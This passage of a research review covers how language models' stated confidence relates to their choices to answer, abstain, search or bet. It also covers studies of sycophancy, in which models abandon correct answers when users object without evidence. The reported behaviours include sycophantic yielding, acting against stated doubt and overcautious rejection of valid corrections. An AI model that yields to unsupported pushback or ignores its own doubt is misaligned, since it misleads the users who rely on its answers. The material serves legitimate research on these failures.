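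The average combines experiments with different results. Better calibration went with more consistent searching, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.69, but the four correlations for betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the 16 correlations reached that level, the one between consistent searching and accuracy on the trivia questions. The results show that a well-calibrated model can act inconsistently, but they can't establish that calibration and consistency are unrelated in general.

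Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may all fail to capture the belief a model acts on. They also suggest that a model may have no single, fixed level of confidence behind its choices.

### Raising the penalty for mistakes

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of separate conversations by asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision together. In their test, RiskEval, they gave ten models from 2025 the scoring behind the break-even rule and varied the stated penalty for a mistake from 0 to 100 points. The confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% at a penalty of 0.1 points to 91% at 10 points and 99% at 100. An ideal model would therefore abstain more often as the penalty rose, except on questions it was almost sure to get right.

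Stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question instead of abstaining more, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of them were usually wrong.

To test whether the stated confidence was useful, the researchers applied the break-even rule to it outside the model. The table shows scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of at least 10 points. The researchers divided the scores by one plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties. A model that always abstained would score 0.

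| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched it | Score from the model's choices | Score from applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

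GPT-5-nano often reported enough doubt that it should have abstained, but answered anyway. Applying the rule removed nearly all its losses, mostly by withholding its answers, so it mainly needs to act on the doubt it already expresses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices matched its stated confidence more often, but that confidence was far too high. It would still have lost heavily if it had followed the rule perfectly, so better calibration would help it directly.

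The rule improved the scores of all ten models on this set, but none did better than always abstaining. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three models scored above zero at these penalties, but none scored above 0.01. On easy school mathematics, the rule made almost no difference because the models were usually both confident and right.

The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer rather than abstain. Abstention is very sensitive to such wording. When Moon tested small open models, different wordings of a 75% confidence target produced average abstention rates between 10% and 35%. A line that permitted abstention without mentioning a target produced an average rate of 55%.

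Moon also found that, on average, the models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the target than when it was below. They responded little to the target even when the prompt gave the probability that an answer was correct. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following the rule exactly), they averaged 0.04.

Two of the models that Moon tested separately did better on this scale, including Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.46. But when Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. A model can apparently apply a threshold to a probability it is given without applying that threshold to its own confidence.

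The kind of incentive matters as well. *I-CALM* (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 70% sure. Raising the penalty to 100 points moved that threshold above 99%, but about 42% of the model's answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but the model should then have abstained every time, since even a right answer earned only 1 point.

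### Deciding whether to release an answer

Newer models seem to act more consistently with their stated confidence when they decide whether to send an answer they can see. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight of them, including Gemma 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no indication that another decision would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know".

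Kumaran measured how well a model's confidence ratings predicted whether it would later send or withhold an answer, and how well they predicted whether the answer was right. The measure for both was AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the model's decision than for its correctness. The difference was about the same in models that reasoned before answering and those that didn't.

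If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will naturally predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right, which could explain this pattern. To check whether this was the whole explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that output probabilities could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether they would withhold an answer (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted whether the answer was right (median 0.49). So the ratings seem to include a readiness to stand by an answer that is separate from the evidence for it.

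This is the strongest sign among these comparisons that stated confidence and choices are connected. It doesn't contradict RiskEval, because AUROC measures only the order in which a model ranks its answers. Suppose a model is right on half of 100 questions and withholds only the five answers it rated lowest. Its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, but it still gives at least 45 wrong answers. Kumaran's experiment had no penalties, so it doesn't show whether the models would have withheld more answers as the penalty for mistakes rose.

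The result also points to a possible drawback of training models to state calibrated confidence. Such training could make a model's confidence ratings more accurate by removing the part that reflects its readiness to stand by an answer. If the model's later decisions still depended on that readiness, the ratings would predict those decisions less well than before.

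## Tests of whether confidence causes abstention

Comparing a model's confidence with its choices can't show that one causes the other. A hard question might lower a model's confidence and separately make it more likely to abstain. To rule this out, researchers have to change the confidence and see whether the decision changes. A Google DeepMind team did this in a four-phase experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that confidence affects what models do.

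### Measuring confidence, then offering a way out

The researchers turned 1,000 hard factual questions into a multiple-choice test with four options. In the first phase, models had to pick one. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In another request, they showed the model its answer and asked for a rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Models could not yet abstain, so neither measure could reflect a decision to do so.

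The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry."

The researchers described the results with a curve:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp[(C − T) / τ])

C is the model's confidence, T is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T was 77% and τ was about 20 percentage points. The curve therefore implies that GPT-4o abstains 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97%.

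For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily Wikipedia searches turned up relevant text. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The other three models showed the same general pattern, but their thresholds differed widely:

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention rate | Accuracy on questions it answered | Estimated accuracy on questions it withheld | Threshold T |
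|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% | 38% |

The estimates for questions a model declined to answer come from subtracting the number it still answered correctly from the number it answered correctly in the first phase. They rest on the assumption that the model would otherwise have answered as before. If so, about two thirds of the answers DeepSeek withheld would have been right. Its confidence predicted when it would abstain, but much of the abstention was unnecessary.

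The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly often when a prompt encourages them to.

### Raising and lowering confidence

In the third phase, the researchers used activation steering to change Gemma's confidence directly. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers used the difference between the groups' average internal activity as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activity while it answered 500 new questions.

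Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering.

A mediation analysis then examined two ways steering might affect abstention. It might change how much probability Gemma gives its best answer relative to abstaining, or it might change the decision rule, so that Gemma abstains more or less often at the same level of confidence. The researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to the shift in probability and 26.2% to the change in the rule. When they controlled for question difficulty, the share attributed to the shift in probability was 71.0%.

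The steering result is convincing, but the mediation result is weaker than it looks. The measured shift in confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma always chose the most probable option. A fall in that probability is therefore nearly the same thing as abstaining less, rather than a separate cause of it.

The steering direction may also include a general tendency to withhold answers, in addition to confidence, because the researchers built it by comparing strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found signs of such a tendency. They calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. For ambiguity, they compared pairs of questions, such as one about the release date of "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*"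 and the same question without the year.

Steering Qwen3-4B with these directions changed how often it abstained, while random directions had no effect. But a direction calculated for one cause of abstention also affected abstention from other causes. A model's confidence in a fact has little to do with whether a request is harmful, so what the directions share is probably closer to "withhold this" than to "this may be wrong". Adding the directions also made the model abstain on questions it should have answered.

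### Telling models where to set the threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right and to answer only if the estimate was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. Confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions a model would decline to answer, and in GPT-4o it mattered about as much as the threshold.

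The models did not follow the thresholds exactly. A model that is 80% confident should answer and abstain equally often when the threshold is 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was evenly split at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. At least by the researchers' measure of confidence, all four were therefore more cautious at this level than the instructions required.

At first the instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Their result therefore shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but not that it usually will.

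Moon's small models, by contrast, barely reacted to stated targets. The DeepMind team used larger models and also described abstention differently, as asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice, with no stated penalty. A model might choose such help more readily than it would leave a question unanswered.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Most of these results use confidence calculated from output probabilities. The models' ratings of their own answers predicted accuracy less well, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for output probabilities. When the models were free to choose whether to abstain, the ratings still predicted abstention about as well as output probabilities did, and combining the two measures predicted it better than either alone.

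The ratings can't have caused the abstentions, because each model gave its ratings in a separate request and had no access to them when it decided whether to abstain. Both probably draw on the same internal state. The researchers tested this by training linear probes, which are simple statistical models that make predictions from a model's internal activity. Gemma's activity just before it answered predicted both measures of confidence. It also contained information that neither measure captured about whether Gemma would later abstain.

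The same activity only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. Any information it added about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. So there was no sign that Gemma's abstentions depended on internal information about which answers were wrong that those measures missed.

In the follow-up by Kumaran, who led the four-phase study, ratings also predicted the model's decision better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. Output probabilities predicted both about equally well on average, as expected if they affect the decision only by tracking the evidence for the answer.

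Probes of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Immediately after the model had answered, and before any prompt mentioned abstaining, its internal activity predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROC for predicting abstention was only 0.68. Most of the model's readiness to commit to an answer therefore seems to form as it considers the options and chooses one.

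Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with a direction based on its confidence ratings, after removing the part that overlapped with output probabilities. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. The model gave these ratings before it was offered abstention, so this direction is less likely to have come from choices between answering and abstaining. But if the ratings partly reflect readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, the direction probably does too. The test covered only one model, because the directions for confidence ratings and output probabilities overlapped too much to separate in Gemma 3.

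Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals that control a model's style and caution without tying them closely to whether its answers are right. On this view, training should target the internal state that the confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain both depend on, as well as the rating itself.

### Uncertainty that does not reach the answer

Models can also detect that something is unfamiliar and still answer as if it were familiar. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) studies this using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can without asserting more than they know. For example, someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could say "Australia" instead of inventing a town.

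The researchers asked models from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, to complete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". They then replaced the real names with similar invented ones. In a sample, the invented names rarely appeared in the models' training data, while the real ones typically appeared hundreds of times.

In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes generally distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. In two of the models, probes could also predict whether the next words would be specific or general. Yet these two models overwhelmingly gave specific completions, even for invented names. Larger models also assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific completion than to correct but vague ones such as "his hometown", while smaller models did the opposite.

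This is weak evidence about assistants. The Pythia models were trained only to continue text, and in most text the words "was born in" are followed by a place name. A specific name is a reasonable prediction even if the model lacks the information to identify the right place. The models also had no instruction to be truthful and no explicit option to abstain. The study does show that information about unfamiliarity can be present in a model's internal activity without making its answers more cautious.

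Such information would not reveal every error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether its answer is true. A false answer based on a strong learned association can involve much the same internal process as a correct one. The model might then be confident in the false answer and give it, even if it always abstained when its confidence was low.

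### How confidence can control choices that are still bad

The steering results and the action-belief gap, the mismatch between models' confidence and their choices, can both be true. Confidence can control when a model abstains even if the model's threshold for abstaining is badly placed. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that models kept answering under heavy penalties even when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain.

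Suppose a model faces 100 questions in five groups of 20, with confidence of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in each group respectively. It is perfectly calibrated, so it would get 19, 16, 12, 8 and 4 right. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. The table compares three versions of the model with different thresholds for answering. The last two columns show what would happen if researchers lowered or raised each version's confidence by 25 percentage points on every question without changing the answers it would give.

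| Abstains below | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score | Abstentions | Abstentions, confidence lowered | Abstentions, confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55 | 25 | −20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 16 | 80 | 100 | 60 |

Confidence fully determines abstention in all three versions, and a steering experiment would detect the effect in each. But the version with the 30% threshold does worse than a model that always abstains, which would score 0. Its calibration is already perfect, so it needs a higher threshold rather than better calibration.

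Real models' thresholds vary almost this much. By the break-even rule, Gemma's threshold of 38% would suit a penalty of about 0.6 points per mistake, and GPT-4o's 77% would suit about 3.3 points. Both models received the same prompt, which mentioned no penalty, so at most one of their thresholds can have been right for the same stakes.

Prompts can also change the threshold for abstaining. The four-phase study offered abstention as a numbered option and urged caution, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer". When Kumaran removed the warning from the prompt in the follow-up, models abstained less, but their confidence ratings still predicted whether they would abstain better than whether they would be correct. Wang and colleagues also expected models to work out the right threshold from a penalty, while the fourth phase of the four-phase study stated the threshold in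 the prompt.

This explanation accounts well for abstention and for some of Pal and colleagues' findings about search. A model with a curve as gradual as GPT-4o's will sometimes search when it is fairly confident and answer when it is not, even if confidence affects every decision. The explanation doesn't account for models betting against their own forecasts. Caution might lead a model to bet less or not at all, but it gives the model no reason to back the side it considers overpriced. The causal evidence is about abstention, and confidence may have less influence on other choices.

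### From trained words to changed decisions

Steering shows that internal confidence can affect abstention in some models. It doesn't show that training a model to state its confidence differently would affect abstention through the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their steering affects abstention, so their work doesn't settle this either.

Some evidence suggests that training models to state their confidence changes more than their wording. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models to do this after reasoning and found that it sharpened a confidence-related structure already present in the original model. That makes an effect on abstention more plausible. But the four-phase study found that stated confidence and output probabilities carry partly separate information, so training could sharpen a signal that has little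 influence on whether the model abstains.

Words can also affect a decision more directly if the model writes them before deciding. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested this with models that could answer a question themselves or call a tool for help. They let each model reason, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" before it continued. The text before the inserted sentence was the same in both versions.

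Across nine open-weight models and two sets of questions, the models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was 53 to 70 points in two larger models. But the extra caution was poorly targeted. A change from the model's decision without an inserted sentence counted as appropriate if the model switched to calling the tool on a question it got wrong unaided, or switched to answering one it got right. A median of 42% of changes were appropriate, only 2 points more than expected from random changes.

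The researchers supplied the doubt whether or not the model was likely to be wrong, so this does not test training. It does suggest that it matters when a trained model expresses its confidence. In the RLCR experiments, the confidence figure came too late to affect the answer. A model trained to express doubt while still reasoning might seek help more often, but it would seek help on the right questions only if it expressed doubt mainly where it was likely to fail.

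## How models respond when a user says they are wrong

When a user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a humble model would check its answer and change it only if the check or some new evidence favoured another one. A model that apologises and changes its answer simply because the user objected is pliable, though it may seem humble.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for telling sycophancy from legitimate agreement: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion or an objection; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move makes the reply less faithful to the evidence. Changing an answer because the user supplied good evidence doesn't meet the last condition, so it counts as updating.

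A model's apologies don't show whether it has changed its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions and recorded both their wording and their final answers. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. When Qwen3-4B kept a right answer, it never conceded in words, yet it abandoned 14% of its right answers.

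Most training experiments on this subject train models directly to keep or change their answers. They show how training one behavior affects related behaviors, but not whether training a model to express doubt would make it change its answers. The nearest evidence on that is mixed. Wu and colleagues' incapable versions of Llama changed their answers much more often after pushback, but their incapable versions of Qwen and Gemma did so hardly more often.

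### Two rates and how they balance

To separate pliability from humility, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, use two rates:

- **Unsupported yielding** is the share of initially right answers that a model drops when a user objects without giving evidence.
- **Rational updating** is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after receiving relevant evidence.

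A good model has a low rate of yielding and a high rate of updating. A model that never changes its answer has a rate of zero for both, which is the best possible result for yielding and the worst for updating.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it gives way on 20% of the right answers, it loses 16. If it corrects 50% of the wrong ones, it gains 10, so the follow-up messages leave it with 74 right answers, 6 fewer than before. In general, if a is the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it drops and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

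change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The change is zero when k = c(1 − a)/a, which is 12.5% in this example. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so the same correction rate offsets less yielding. At 95% accuracy, that rate would offset yielding on only 2.6% of right answers.

Lee applies this equation to challenges that contain no evidence, and rearranges it to show that such challenges raise accuracy whenever a is below c/(c + k), which is 71% with the figures above. The model would therefore lose accuracy on a set of questions if it initially answered 80% of them correctly, but gain 8 points on a harder set if it initially answered 60% correctly.

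The calculation assumes every answer receives a follow-up message. Real users probably object more often to wrong answers. If they challenged all 20 wrong answers but only a quarter of the right ones, the model would lose 4 right answers and gain 10. Experiments that challenge every answer can compare models, but they don't show whether objections help or harm in ordinary use.

### Training models to resist pressure

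Ma and colleagues tested whether training a model to resist pressure from users also makes it less responsive to evidence. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts about obscure subjects (PopQA), claims to judge true or false (EX-FEVER) and math word problems (AQuA). After each answer, the model received either a user message that suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or a reference note supporting the right answer.

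Before training, average yielding was 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 50% in Gemma-3-4B and 17% in Qwen3-8B. Average updating was between 54% and 64%. It was 7 to 15 points lower when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, so updating depended partly on who supplied the information as well as on its content.

The researchers then used preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. They trained one version of each model to keep right answers under pressure, another to correct wrong answers when given evidence, and a third to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1, in percentage points. The updating figures are for notes that were not presented as the user's opinion.

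| Dataset | Trained to resist: yielding | Trained to resist: updating | Trained to update: yielding | Trained to update: updating | Trained on both: yielding | Trained on both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

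Training models to resist pressure had its worst side effect on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 32.9 points but updating also fell, by about 50 points. On PopQA, the same training reduced yielding and increased updating. Training Llama-3.1 on examples of both resisting and updating avoided most of the damage, though yielding still rose on AQuA.

Training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of four models and their datasets. In 9 of those 12, it also worsened at least one measure of updating. Joint training still worsened at least one measure while improving another in 7 of 16 combinations. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the better replies gave similar counts.

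These counts give large and small losses equal weight. For example, they include Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, where updating from the user's own claims fell by 3 points, or roughly two answers on a test set of about 120 questions.

EX-FEVER may also exaggerate the conflict. It has only two possible answers, so a model that reversed its verdict after any message would score 100% on both yielding and updating. The original Llama-3.1 came close, reversing 91% of its right answers under pressure and correcting 80% of its wrong ones after seeing a note. Some of the updating it lost in training may have been indiscriminate reversal. On AQuA, which has five options, a model that abandons a wrong answer must still choose the right one from the other four. Updating there fell by 18 points, and by 53 points when the user presented the worked solution as their own view, so the conflict is real in at least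 some cases.

Unlike the other models, Qwen3 yielded more after it was trained to resist pressure, by 5 to 17 points on all four datasets. It had yielded the least before training, which left less room for improvement but doesn't explain why the training made it worse.

Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence are hard to separate because they rely on the same parts of a model. The 50 neurons most involved in each overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and dataset. The average changes in internal activity also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

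This evidence is weaker than it looks because both calculations compare a model's activity with and without a follow-up message, so they would also pick up any general reaction to receiving one. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 in a related comparison, but withdrew the result after shuffling the labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. When Ma and colleagues removed the overlap between their two directions before steering, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to only 10 of 36.

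### Rejecting corrections from users

Training against sycophancy can also make models reject users who are right. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 questions that models had initially answered wrongly. The user then replied, "I think the answer is [correct answer]", and added, "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned to disagree with users' false claims accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

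One proposed method, SMART, trains how a model reasons before it replies. SMART first searches through possible lines of reasoning, exploring more branches where the model is less certain of the next step. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for a correct final answer and for each step that reduces its uncertainty about that answer.

The table compares methods on LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The middle column comes from a separate test in which the user's question contained a false suggestion.

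| Method | Accuracy despite a false suggestion | Correct suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7–12% | – |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 28–37% | 36–50% |
| SMART | 43–50% | 65–80% |

Step-by-step prompting made models receptive to both right and wrong suggestions, while fine-tuning made them more sceptical of both. SMART did well on both tests, which suggests that the models had learned to judge the suggestions. The original models answered 48% to 57% of the questions correctly without a false suggestion, so SMART recovered most of the accuracy they lost when given one.

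However, a hesitant user who suggests an answer gives almost no evidence for it, so accepting the correction isn't rational updating as Ma and colleagues define it. A model could reasonably check its work in response and then keep its original answer. The low acceptance rates after fine-tuning still show a problem, because the same models accepted correct suggestions at rates 27 to 40 percentage points higher when they were only prompted to reason step by step.

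### Following sources other than the user

Researchers often explain sycophancy as a learned attempt to win the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy is mainly a flawed form of a useful ability, revising an answer using information in the prompt. On this view, the model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight.

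Researchers gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two frontier models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied its stated source. The models followed the claim more often when it was attributed to an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it was attributed to the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often than the user's.

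An unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed friend or stranger. To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models understood these instructions, since they could answer questions about them and used them in a separate points game where it mattered who saw the reply. This counts against a deliberate attempt to please the reader, though training for approval could still have left a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer.

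The researchers then compared how often models adopted an answer from the user with how often they adopted one from a credible source. In half of the questions, the model had initially been wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and credible sources 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore resisted false claims partly by resisting claims in general, including useful corrections, so its lower rate of following users does not by itself show that it is less sycophantic.

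Neither model clearly did better. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between users and credible sources (20 percentage points, against 6 for Opus 5), but it accepted almost anything a credible source was said to have endorsed. Opus 5 may have had reason to be cautious, since a prompt saying that a professor chose option C doesn't prove that one did.

Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. Across the frontier models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87. Comparing the same model with and without the warning is more informative than comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, because only the prompt changes.

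### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

A correlation doesn't show that the two behaviours share a mechanism, so Shapira and colleagues also intervened inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given way to a user, then estimated how much each weight contributed to those replies. If ℓ is the model's loss on a reply, which is higher when the model finds the reply less likely, then setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

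−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

When researchers removed selected weights from Llama, the share of answers it changed after the user pushed back fell from 85% to 49%, and its performance on general tests stayed about the same. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Removing the selected weights also worked on new questions and on kinds of pressure that the researchers had not used to select them.

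The selection had used no examples of credible sources either, yet the models also became less responsive to those sources. The table shows how much different claims raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is that answer's probability.

| Model and claim | Before removal | After removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: user suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
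| Llama: reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen: user suggests a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen: reliable source suggests the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

Before the removal, an average shift from a reliable source would have raised Llama's probability for a right answer from 1% to about 82%. Afterwards, it would have raised it to only 15%. In Llama, the removal weakened useful corrections proportionally more than the user's false suggestions. In Qwen, it weakened the false suggestions proportionally more.

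When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but the difference in overlap suggests that some methods might affect one more than the other. The intervention also had no consistent effect on excessive praise or emotional validation, so these may have other causes.

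### Giving models room to reason

In their behavioural tests, Shapira and colleagues told models to return only the letter of an option. A model that must reply at once has little opportunity to work out whether an objection is justified. Lee tested whether this matters by asking a model a question, objecting with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then limiting the length of its reply before reading its final answer.

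| Model and questions | Maximum reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
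| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies made the models much better at correcting their wrong answers but had much less effect on how often they abandoned right ones. An objection with no evidence raised accuracy in all three cases because it prompted the models to check their work. OLMo-2 7B gained less from longer replies. Its accuracy on the school science questions was 76.6% before the challenge, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2%, and fell by 1.2 points afterward, a difference that could be due to chance.

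Lee also tested whether one general tendency determined if the model kept or changed its answer. Lee used a probe to find patterns in the model's internal activity, after the objection but before the reply, that distinguished wrong answers it would keep from wrong answers it would correct. Lee then applied the same probe to answers that had been right. If one tendency governed both cases, the probe should also predict which right answers the model would drop.

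With short replies, it did so better than chance in all three models tested and added information beyond the model's initial confidence, but with long replies it added none. The internal activity was the same in both conditions because the model had not yet begun to reply, so the difference must have arisen during the reasoning. This suggests that yielding and self-correction are closely linked when a model answers quickly, but can occur separately when it works through the question again.

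That would make the trade-off less fundamental than the weight-removal experiment suggests, but Lee's study doesn't show that a model allowed to reason before answering can be trained to yield less without harm. The steering tests mostly used replies with no reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, steering cut the rate of dropping right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate of corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the user's objection never included an argument or named another answer.

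Reasoning also didn't stop models from abandoning high-confidence answers. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers to which it had initially given a probability of at least 90%. In Beigi and colleagues' tests on older models, step-by-step reasoning didn't protect against false suggestions. A bare objection prompts the model to redo its work, but if the user suggests a specific answer, the model may produce reasoning to justify it.

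### Where the tendency to give way comes from

If one stage of training causes models to back down without good reason, developers could try to change that stage. A common explanation is that preference training causes it, since people often prefer replies that agree with them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* by comparing 13 versions of models from five families, including base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions saved after fine-tuning on example conversations and after preference training.

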